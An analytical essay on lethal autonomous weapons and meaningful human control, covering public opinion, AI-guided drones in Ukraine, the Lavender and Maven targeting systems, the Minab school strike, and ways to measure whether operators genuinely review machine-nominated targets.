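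That autonomous system was the least popular use in every country. Support for lethal uses fell as the machine's role grew, most sharply when the human no longer had a role. But people did not firmly reject even the autonomous system. Its average rating was below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, so the British average was only about a tenth of a point below it.

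The researchers also measured moral opposition by asking people whether they agreed, for example, that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable. Across all six uses combined, this opposition had almost no connection with support for military AI. For the autonomous system alone, however, people who were more strongly opposed tended to be less supportive.

| Attitude | Link with support for all six uses | Link with support for the autonomous lethal system |
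|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI benefits society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Belief that AI is risky | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Moral opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | −0.17 |

These are standardised coefficients, so a number further from zero means a stronger link. People who saw AI as riskier were slightly more supportive, possibly because they feared falling behind countries already developing it. Jungherr and colleagues did not plan the analysis of the autonomous system in advance, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the main results. Their question described a defensive weapon, and they think a question about an offensive one would have shown a stronger link with moral opposition.

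Public opinion has some weight in this debate because the Martens Clause, a long-established rule of the law of war, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". Heyns reads the clause as prohibiting weapons that offend those dictates. An average rating close to the middle of the scale is weak evidence that these weapons offend the public conscience, and equally weak evidence that the public approves of them.

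Even a clear majority would not settle the moral question, because a survey records what people think, not whether their reasons are good. The strongest predictor of support for the autonomous system was a general belief in AI's benefits, which the researchers measured partly by asking whether AI would boost the economy and help political parties communicate with voters. Neither benefit bears on whether a machine should be allowed to kill someone. People might also answer differently if told that the machine made fewer or more mistakes than a soldier, but the survey did not test this. It did not include Ukraine or any other country in an active war, where people are much more likely to face these weapons.

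## The case for letting the machine fire

The military case for automatic firing is most pressing in Ukraine, which the Ipsos survey left out. Armed forces there and elsewhere give four reasons to let a machine fire: attacks arrive faster than a person can decide, jamming cuts the link to the operator, there are more weapons than operators, and an enemy that lets its machines fire gains an advantage. Each reason supports a different kind of automation, and one can accept any of them without accepting the rest, though supporters often present them together as a single argument from military necessity.

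### Speed and automatic missile defence

If a crew detects a missile too late to decide how to respond, the missile will probably hit unless someone has already authorised the machine to fire. If this argument is sound, it justifies automatic fire at objects that arrive too fast for a person to judge, but not at a truck that the crew has watched for two hours.

Officers can allow automatic fire without letting the machine choose targets freely. For example, the officers of a ship passing through a strait might let a gun fire by itself only at objects that are within five kilometres and heading for the ship (the zone) and are flying low at more than 250 metres a second (the target type), and only for the 20 minutes the ship spends near a hostile coast (the duration). The figures are invented, but limits like these can exclude many objects. They would have kept the gun from firing at Iran Air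 Flight 655, which was flying at about 195 metres a second and above 12,000 feet, according to the Vincennes' recordings.

Tight limits also let some attackers through. A propeller-driven attack drone is much slower than a missile, so a gun set to fire only at missile speeds would not fire at the drone. If the officers lowered the minimum speed to include such drones, they would also include light aircraft.

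The risk of firing on the wrong aircraft grows with the time the gun is left on automatic. Suppose a friendly or civilian aircraft meets all the conditions once every 500 hours on average. The chance of this happening during the 20 minutes is about 0.07%. If the crew left the gun on automatic for a month, the chance would be 76%.

A person controls this kind of weapon mainly by switching the automatic mode on and off. Before switching it on, the officer needs to know which friendly and civilian aircraft are due nearby, but an officer who waits too long may lose the ship. While the mode is on, the officer watches for changes that make it unsafe, such as an approaching rescue helicopter, and switches it off in time.

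The limits on automatic fire can also fail. In February 1991, the automatic gun on the American frigate USS Jarrett fired at decoy material that the battleship USS Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile, and several rounds hit the Missouri. A rule against firing towards friendly ships might have prevented this. The Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down in 2003 had met the computer's criteria for a missile, so automatic fire would also have killed its crew.

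The speed argument also applies to small drones. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) describes a Ukrainian company's plan for sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench and launch themselves at incoming attack drones. The targets would have nobody on board, although an explosion overhead could injure soldiers below.

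Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* takes the argument much further with "hyperwar", the idea that decisions in war will become too fast for human minds. Its example is a duel between Russian attack drones and Ukrainian interceptors in which people only watch. Even if that description is accurate, it covers only machines destroying other machines.

The hardest case for a human decision is an enemy soldier who appears for two seconds and is about to shoot. A defender could die while the gun waits for approval, so speed is a real argument for an automatic gun here. However, the gun would have to recognise in those two seconds that the person is an enemy and is not surrendering, which is much harder than recognising a fast object on a collision course.

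### Jamming and drones that finish the attack

Jamming drowns out the radio signal between a drone and its pilot. Some Russian jammers protect only the 200 to 300 metres around a valuable target, according to CSIS, so a drone may lose its link just before impact. Ukrainian firms sell last-mile guidance to deal with this problem. With one common system, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and locks on to it. Software then steers the drone into the target, and the pilot can make small corrections if the link still works.

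The same method now works at longer range. Okunev (2026), in *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front*, describes how operators confirm a target far behind the front and place a cursor over the vehicle. The drone then follows it, even if the driver speeds up. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of these drones in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting.

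The jamming argument, if sound, shows that a drone must be able to finish an attack without a link, but not that the drone must choose the target, because the pilot can do that before the link fails.

A pilot who has lost the link still cannot call off the attack, and this matters more as software recognises targets from farther away. CSIS reports that the recognition range has grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat, and up to two in good conditions. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 300 metres in 15 seconds and a kilometre in 50. In 50 seconds, a truck moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 700 metres, which could take it from an empty road into a market.

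Evidence on how well the guidance works is mixed. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Trench Art, a defence news site, says AI guidance came into wide use on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range ones in 2026. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, judges that the longer-range drones are having a noticeable effect on the front line.

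| Result | Who supplied it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Last-mile guidance raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80% | Soldiers and manufacturers interviewed by CSIS | A controlled trial |
| A unit with Hornets makes as many successful strikes in a day as it used to make in a week | The unit itself, quoted by Okunev | The separate effect of better tactics and intelligence, which the unit also credits |
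| 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 | Outside analysts, cited by RSIS | The number of drones launched |
| The guidance is "raw" and has trouble with moving targets | A Ukrainian manufacturer in May 2025, cited by the Institute for the Study of War | Measurements, and any later improvements |

None of these compares similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the guidance. The interview figures are the most useful but the easiest to misread. CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, but a rise in the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80% is a 3.5- to 8-fold increase. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time, so their gain would be at most about 2.7-fold. The guidance probably helps a great deal, mostly by making up for poor links and inexperienced pilots.

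Both sides in Ukraine also counter jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed and keeps the pilot in control until impact, though the cable has its own limitations. Jamming may also be a smaller obstacle than people assume. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer from Ukraine's Azov corps estimates that jamming makes up about 10% of the effort against drones, which also includes nets, shotguns and interceptors. The share may differ elsewhere on the front.

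### Drones that choose their own targets

Jamming would justify delegation only if it cut the link before the pilot could find a target. Russia seems to have fielded drones for this situation. The best-documented case is the petrol-station attack in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which Sparrow discussed. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian investigators found that the drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. The computer was not encrypted, so the investigators could examine the code and see what kinds of target it was meant to recognise.

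This is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's claim, because it comes from wreckage and code. But the investigators work for one side in the war, and the newspaper's photographs showed other drones, not the one that killed three people. That attack also does little to show that machine targeting works well. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the propane tanks it was apparently heading for.

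The evidence on another Russian drone, the V2U, conflicts. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably used it in combat as a fully autonomous weapon. Part of the evidence is that captured examples lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. But Kohanets reports in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia's AI-powered V2U strike drone* that an operator can take over through a mobile-phone connection. Both accounts could be true if Russia builds more than one version.

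Ukraine has tested such systems too. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told the New York Times about trials in Crimea that had no reported deaths. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes the earlier swarm attack near Bakhmut, disclosed by a manufacturer, as a one-off test in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that people worked out the deaths afterwards from piloted drones' video. The test therefore provides little evidence of how the machines chose their targets or what they missed.

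Target recognition seems to be the weak point. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a Ukrainian officer says that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. The founder of a German company says in the same article that its software identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. That number is the software's confidence in its own label. Measuring its accuracy would require testing it on objects whose identity is known, including civilian vehicles.

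### More weapons than operators

Ukraine has many drones but is short of soldiers. The Institute for the Study of War estimates that Ukraine made nearly three million small piloted attack drones in 2025, or about 8,000 a day. A Ukrainian drone developer told Euromaidan Press that with autonomous weapons a single operator could control strikes on several targets at once.

Production figures alone don't prove a shortage of people to make decisions, because 800 pilots on duty could use the whole daily output if each could fly ten drones a day. The real shortage is of skilled pilots, and automating the flying helps with that. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

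Under the earlier formula, which leaves out waiting time, one operator could approve targets for up to 21 drones if each flew itself for 40 minutes and then needed two minutes of attention. But if five drones found trucks at the same moment, the last would have to wait eight minutes for the operator, and its truck might be gone. Requiring approval for every shot will therefore sometimes lose targets. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the target, as it did with missed prompts.

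A commander could avoid the queue by approving a group attack once, but this can mean very different things. The operator may confirm each of 12 vehicles in a convoy and then give a single order to attack them all, which saves button presses but still requires a judgement on every vehicle. The operator may instead look at the convoy as a whole and approve it. Or a commander may approve attacks on any fuel tanker found on a stretch of road before dark, which delegates the choice of individual targets to the machine.

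Judging the convoy only as a whole makes mistakes likely even if the software is fairly accurate. If each of the 12 vehicles has an independent 5% chance of being civilian, there is a 46% chance that at least one is. An operator might be right to approve a strike on any one vehicle but not on all 12. Expected civilian deaths also add up across the vehicles, so the commander has to weigh the total for the whole attack.

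Some limits would make a single approval for a whole convoy safer. The system could cap the number of shots, end the approval after a few minutes or as soon as tracking fails, and exclude any vehicle that joins the convoy later. It could also let the operator remove one vehicle without cancelling the approval for the rest. Each limit brings back some of the work that group approval was meant to save.

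Commanders give each unit, including the Azov officer's, a section of road, intelligence staff set the priority vehicle types, and the drones go out to "hunt". The officer told TWZ that the drones could find and hit a vehicle by themselves, but that unit policy leaves the decision to the operator. He also said that a person "usually" makes it, which is a weaker commitment. If commanders dropped the policy, the choice of road and vehicle type would be the last human decision before a drone killed someone.

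Large swarms would make this arrangement harder to maintain. Bajak (2023) reports in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that American officials insisted people would always be in control, while outside experts expected swarms to push people into supervisory roles. In March 2025, CSIS found that Ukraine had not yet fielded true swarms, in which drones communicate and make decisions together.

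### An enemy who delegates

Danylo Tsvok, head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told AP that Ukraine has to make decisions faster than its enemy to survive. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia-Ukraine war* predicts that the side with the advantage in autonomous systems will have the upper hand in the next phase of the war. The fear is that a country that insists on human decisions will lose to one that lets machines decide.

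This argument depends on the other three, because delegation helps an enemy only if it lets them fire sooner, fight through jamming or use more weapons than their operators could handle. Copying the enemy may also be the wrong response. If Russia sends drones that choose their own targets, Ukraine has a good reason to build automatic defences against drones, but that alone is not a reason to let its own drones choose which people to kill.

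Much of the speed Tsvok wants can come from parts of the engagement other than the firing decision. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that Ukraine's military uses AI to analyse more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month. Suppose finding a target takes 30 minutes and approving the attack takes one. Removing the approval would save only about 3% of the time. But if AI cuts the search to five minutes, the approval becomes a sixth of the total, and commanders will feel more pressure to remove it.

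Russia seems to have moved quickly. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, says Russia has put AI on its cheapest drone along the whole front. It is less clear how much Russia has gained by letting the machine choose. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia deliberately strikes gas stations in Ukraine's Kharkiv, mayor says* (2026), AI drones struck 11 petrol stations in Kharkiv in one week. Petrol stations don't move, so a person could have chosen each one before launch and still avoided jamming.

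The risk of friendly fire is a practical reason to keep a person in charge of firing. DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, makes machine guns that use AI to detect and track people, but an operator does the firing. Its representative told the BBC that soldiers on both sides may wear the same uniform, so the AI might not tell them apart. He did not rule out automatic firing once the company has more experience. His caution is more persuasive than most manufacturers' claims because the company would presumably like to sell a more capable gun.

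Weapons can escalate a conflict by accident even when they work as designed. Suppose two hostile countries guard a border with weapons that return fire automatically, and each country's weapons fire by mistake about once a year. If a person had to approve the return fire, some of these mistakes would end with a single shot and an urgent telephone call. With automatic return fire, the countries would exchange fire about every six months, and each government might believe that the other had attacked first. People also shoot back in error, especially when frightened, so requiring approval would reduce this risk without removing it. Automatic missile defences are less dangerous in this respect because destroying a missile kills nobody on the other side.

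Human control also does little to restrain an enemy who wants to kill civilians. The case for human approval assumes that the operator is trying to obey the law. The Institute for the Study of War notes that operators of piloted drones can see exactly what they are about to hit, yet Russian operators have attacked civilians so often that people call the practice a "human safari". A United Nations inquiry concluded that these tactics amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

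### Approval by default, veto in emergencies

Armed forces could require a person's approval when there is time and allow automatic fire otherwise. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, propose roughly this for very fast weapons. The operator would have to consent to each action until almost no time remained, after which the system would act unless the operator vetoed it. They argue that requiring consent keeps operators engaged and so reduces automation bias. Both worked for a defence contractor, and they were proposing research, not reporting a test.

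The design has a serious weakness if the machine decides what counts as an emergency. Suppose a system tracks 1,000 aircraft and missiles and marks 20 as too urgent to wait for human approval, two of them wrongly. People would carefully review the other 980, but the system would fire at those two unless someone vetoed it within seconds. The Tornado would have been one of these mistakes. An enemy could also exploit the rule by sending cheap decoys to trigger the automatic mode.

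If an officer has to switch the mode by hand, one faulty classification can't both trigger the emergency mode and determine the target. But in a surprise attack, the officer may switch too late. As a compromise, the system could switch itself only for fast, low objects close to the ship, then go back to requiring approval after a few seconds.

Cowen and Williams also warn about "brittle" automation, which compensates for a growing problem until it suddenly fails. Their example is an unmanned boat that increases engine power to hold its position against a strong current or a fouled propeller. If the display shows only that the boat is in position, the operator doesn't learn of the problem until the engine reaches its limit. They want the system to show how hard it is working and to hand back control in stages. This matters for any design that switches between approval and veto, because an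 operator who suddenly has to take over a failing system as a missile approaches will probably do no better than the machine.

Another design lets the machine fire by itself at missiles and drones, which carry no people, but requires a person to approve attacks on vehicles, crewed aircraft and soldiers. This fits the speed argument well and avoids most of the moral objections. It still relies on the machine to tell a missile from an aircraft, which the Patriot computer failed to do.

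A weapon may also have automatic firing built in but switched off. DevDroid's guns could gain the option later, and the Azov officer's drones already have it. An army can then require human approval in ordinary conditions and drop it in a crisis without buying new weapons. But this safeguard depends on the commander's willingness to leave the setting alone while losing a battle. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such battlefield incentives will displace human decisions about proportionate force and avoiding civilians. An enemy can hardly tell which setting a weapon is on, so each side may assume the other has turned on automatic firing, or soon will, and do so first.

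## When human control is real and when it is nominal

An army can set a weapon to require a person's approval for each attack and still have little control over what the weapon attacks, if that person can't spot a mistake or doesn't feel free to refuse. A stricter standard, usually called meaningful human control, requires a person's control over force to be effective as well as formal.

### What "meaningful" adds

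Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The group objected to machines that apply force with no human control, and did not think a person was really in control if they pressed "fire" whenever a computer prompted them. The vagueness of "meaningful" made it easier for governments to discuss the principle before they agreed on the details, but also let each government interpret the word to fit its own policy.

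Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to define meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). They proposed that operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be well designed and tested, and the operators properly trained. Horowitz and Scharre warned against a standard so strict that ordinary weapons have never met it.

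The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a more abstract test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They require the whole system, including its people and procedures, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They also require its actions to be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

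Suppose a bus pulls up beside the truck that the drone crew is watching. The risk to the passengers is a reason to hold fire, so the system passes the first test if the attack stops, whether the pilot or the software notices the bus. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 pressed the button themselves, but their system fails this test because it responded to a mistaken classification rather than to the fact that the aircraft was friendly.

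On this account, having a person at the trigger is not enough for control and may not be necessary. That will not satisfy anyone who wants a human to decide for the sake of the victim's dignity. The test is also harder to apply than a rule requiring a person to fire the weapon, because an inspector would have to check how the system behaves when the facts change.

### Command in place of control

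In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the idea of control is too restrictive for machines that can act by themselves. They draw on earlier reviews that found four common elements in definitions of control: trained operators with clear information, a usable way to intervene, a tested and predictable system, and accountability from design to retirement. They object that constant oversight depends on a data link the enemy can jam and gives up the speed that made autonomy attractive.

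One proposed alternative is to treat the machine as a subordinate under "mission command", in which officers state a purpose and limits and let their juniors decide how to proceed. In a fictional example, a robot vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message that fails to get through, then takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway along it.

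It is sensible for an ambulance to use its own judgement when its message fails, but the same rule would be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose a commander orders a drone to attack trucks on a stretch of road and to report back if civilians are nearby. Under this rule, jamming would remove the restriction, and the commander's reply could arrive after the missile had struck. It would be safer to make the drone hold fire until it got an answer, but it would then need the commander's approval in those cases.

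Like Sparrow's critics, Hepworth and colleagues say that someone is always responsible, because people decide to deploy the machine. But that person's control over a particular attack depends on how tight the limits were. Mission command describes well what a ship's officer does when setting the zone, target type and duration for an automatic gun, but it is a much less convincing substitute for having someone look at a target such as a truck.

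### When software selects the evidence

*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, by the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026), raises a problem that arises before the decision to fire. It concerns agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These agents can plan a task and carry it out in steps. One could, for example, combine drone video, intercepted calls and patrol reports into a single account of the situation for a commander. Davidovic says it is unclear how much armed forces already use such agents, though the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for them in everything from campaign planning to carrying out attacks.

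In one of her examples, a commander tells the software that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks it to identify which one. The agent chooses which sensors to use, resolves conflicts between them, and determines when its confidence is high enough and whether to ask a person. It may also change its plan because of data stored from an earlier mission. By the time an officer sees a marked truck, the agent has already made most of the choices that led to that marking.

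Davidovic proposes, as a minimum standard, that human judgement must be part of the explanation of why a target was hit. She compares the officer who approves a strike to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because the police withheld his alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but what the police left out explains the charge. By the same reasoning, she calls a final sign-off on evidence that an agent has selected "little more than window-dressing".

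Although people design and test the agent beforehand, she argues that it revises its own sub-goals too freely for their intentions to explain a particular attack. She also doubts that anyone could supervise it as it works, because there would be so much data that a second AI would have to do the checking, and the person would then be supervising the second AI.

Her comparison supports a narrower conclusion than she draws from it. The police officer who hid the alibi was human, so the problem can arise wherever one party selects the evidence and another decides. A prosecutor who could demand the full file, or find a witness of her own, would not have to rely on the officer's version. The drone crew can watch the truck through a camera, which gives it some evidence the agent did not choose. An officer who approves a missile strike on a distant building from a one-page summary has no such evidence,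 and the argument is very strong in that case.

### What an operator needs

Most of these accounts require the attack to depend on a person's judgement of the facts. It depends on the operator's judgement only if a change in the facts can change the operator's decision and that decision can change the attack. To respond to the facts, the operator needs relevant information, enough time to consider it, and enough understanding of the system to know when to doubt it. To affect the attack, the operator needs the authority to refuse without penalty and a way to stop it.

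For the crew above the road, relevant information includes who is in the truck, who is near it and how old the intelligence is. The label "insurgent vehicle" is a conclusion, so the crew needs to know whether it rests on a week of surveillance or on one sighting last month. The crew also needs at least one source of information that the software did not use.

The time a crew has to judge a strike starts at the last important change in the situation. If a crew has watched for two hours and a bus arrives ten seconds before release, the crew has less than ten seconds to take the bus into account, because the radio and the weapon checklist also take up time.

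The crew can understand the system without reading its code, but they should know that the tracker sometimes jumps to another vehicle after the target passes trees, and roughly how often. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Those figures are too old to show how good Maven is now, but an operator who had known them then would have known when to distrust it.

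A pilot may have the formal right to hold fire and still not feel free to use it. If the commander demands an explanation whenever a target escapes but never asks about the attacks that went ahead, pilots will soon learn that firing is safer for them. Pilots should be protected when they refuse in good faith, even if they turn out to be mistaken, though this protection needn't cover a pilot who refuses everything.

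The crew can stop the attack by not firing, but an operator who can only veto it needs a working data link and a stop command that takes effect in time.

An operator needs all five conditions at once. If each held in 90% of attacks, independently of the others, all five would hold in only 59%. But the conditions probably tend to fail together, because a sudden rush of targets reduces both the time available and the information an operator can absorb. All five would then hold in more than 59% of attacks, but the failures would be concentrated in the most difficult moments.

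In *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks that the speed and scale of military systems stay within their users' cognitive capacities. A coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for operators to have enough time and information for "genuine judgment". How much is enough is still an open question, and Just Security found that the military AI bills before the US Senate in mid-2026 did not specify how much time, information or independence an operator needs.

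### Target lists in Gaza

The best-known allegations about nominal control concern Lavender, an Israeli system. Yuval Abraham reported them in +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the markings were wrong.

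The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently examine each target and confirm that attacking it would be lawful.

Both sides agree that software helped analysts handle information about possible targets. Whether the analysts had real control depends on what they did with the software's output, which the two sides dispute. In the military's account, the analysts would have had their own evidence. The officers say they lacked time and also relevant information, since confirming that someone is a man does not show that he is a fighter. If 10% of 37,000 markings were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, and checking their sex would have cleared only the women.

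Both accounts could be partly true, since busy staff can treat a database as a list of approved targets even when the rules forbid it. Records of what each analyst opened, and for how long, would do much to settle the dispute.

If the officers' figures are right, the short checks were also a choice. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check the whole list in about 206 hours. Giving each name 20 minutes would take 60 times as long, but 50 analysts working eight-hour shifts could do it in about a month.

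### American target lists and the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior American officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Just Security cites reports that the United States selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley (2026), told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* that the Pentagon's systems had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets and cut timelines "from days into seconds".

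A pace of 1,000 targets in 24 hours is a reason for concern, but it does not prove that people stopped checking. One person reviewing them all would have 86 seconds for each, while fifty people sharing the work around the clock would have 72 minutes. Planners may also have studied some targets long before the war, and finding targets faster does not necessarily shorten the review.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, says people make the final targeting decisions, according to Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war*. But Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the committee lacked the detail to know whether a person was always involved in approving strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

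**The Minab school.** On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the dead range from about 150 to 175, most of them children. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a Military Times article on the website of UNDEF, an Argentine defence university. The school also had its own website.

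Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that a preliminary Pentagon assessment pointed to an American missile and that the military then opened a formal investigation. Israel said it had no role. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that an officer from outside Central Command, which ran the war, submitted draft findings in April and that the command has held them since. The Pentagon had not published the inquiry as of late October.

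Unnamed officials are the main source for what went wrong. They told The Washington Post (2026) that the military had the wrong intelligence and mistook the building for an arms depot. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, blames failures in military databases and a missed note that the building was a school. Just Security mentions reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

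The role of AI is less clear. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human error. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the unpublished review had listed overreliance on AI as a contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. A partisan newsletter summarised Bloomberg's report under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which goes well beyond the report by presenting AI as the sole cause.

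According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the Minab site. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, but this is his opinion, not the finding of an investigation. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

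The March and September reports may be consistent. If an old record still described the school as part of the base, software could have passed the error on and people could have trusted the result. The mistake would then have begun with people who failed to update the record, and AI would have made it easier to miss. The building might also have been on the list without any AI.

Either way, approval at the end would have been a weak safeguard. A person who checked the nomination against the same old record would have found that the two matched. Someone who looked at the school's website might have stopped the attack. If commanders did bypass warnings, somebody had the right information but lacked the authority to act on it. Nobody has published how much time the person who approved the strike had to consider it, or what they saw.

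A bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) might not solve this problem. For five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. An outdated database is a non-AI source, so a commander could comply and still hit the school. The second source needs to be current and independent of the first, and the check might well use AI. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare military records with public maps and flag conflicts for a person to review.

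On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was probably the hearing on military AI held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body. Witnesses at that hearing included staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, and the hearing record includes Abraham's article on Lavender. The warning is consistent with what officials have reportedly said about Minab, but it is expert opinion and does not establish what role Maven played there.

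### Measuring control

Armed forces could test whether their operators have real control, and the simplest measure is the time per decision. An operator who reviews 480 nominations in eight hours has 60 seconds for each, with no breaks. If 20 of them are difficult and take ten minutes each, the other 460 get about 37 seconds each.

Decision time limits how much an operator can check. Nobody can study a week of surveillance in 37 seconds, though 37 seconds may be enough to recognise a tank in open desert. A long decision time is weak evidence of careful checking, because the operator may have been answering the radio with the nomination open on the screen. The recorded time may also cover only the last step of a review that took other people days. A better test is whether operators slow down for difficult cases. If they spend the same 40 seconds on a tank in the desert and a house in a city,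 they are probably not examining either very closely.

Refusal rates are even easier to misread. Suppose two units each receive 1,000 nominations and refuse 10 of them, all correctly:

| | Wrong nominations | Refused | Refusal rate | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate software, careful operators | 10 | 10 | 1% | 0 |
| Poor software, careless operators | 100 | 10 | 1% | 90 |

A low refusal rate may therefore reflect good software or bad checking. It is useful only if somebody has measured the software's error rate separately. If 5% of nominations are known to be wrong and an operator approves all 480, the operator has approved about 24 wrong attacks, and their control was nominal that day. Setting a target for refusals would not help, since operators could meet it by refusing valid nominations at random.

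A better test is to plant wrong targets in an exercise and count how many the operators catch. If they catch 6 out of 20, the catch rate is 30%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. This check is unreliable, because even at 54% nearly half the wrong targets would get through. On a day with 24 wrong nominations, a 30% catch rate would leave about 17 wrong attacks, with a range of 11 to 21 across the interval.

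With 200 planted targets and 60 catches, the interval would narrow to roughly 24% to 37%. Small exercises also give weak evidence that control works. Operators who caught all 20 planted targets could still have a true catch rate as low as 83%, missing one wrong target in six.

The catch rate has to be read alongside the share of valid targets that operators refuse. Tossing a coin would catch more of the planted errors, 10 out of 20 on average, but it would also reject half of the valid targets. If the operators who caught six refused only 2% of the valid targets, they were 15 times as likely to refuse a wrong target as a valid one, so they were exercising some judgement, though not nearly enough.

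Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. A tank labelled as a truck tests whether operators look at the picture, but not whether they would notice that a building on an old military record had become a school, which they could learn only from outside the system. Operators who know they are in an exercise may be more alert than usual, so an army would learn more by mixing tests into long, routine training shifts without warning.

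None of these figures measures whether operators feel free to refuse. An army could check that by tracking how often superiors overruled operators who refused, whether those operators had to justify themselves at greater length than colleagues who approved, and whether their next evaluations suffered.

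## What governments require and have agreed

Most governments that have taken a position accept that people must control weapons, but they disagree about whether a person must decide on each attack. No treaty expressly requires a person to make that decision, and the best-known national rule, that of the United States, doesn't require it either.

### The American rule

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate".

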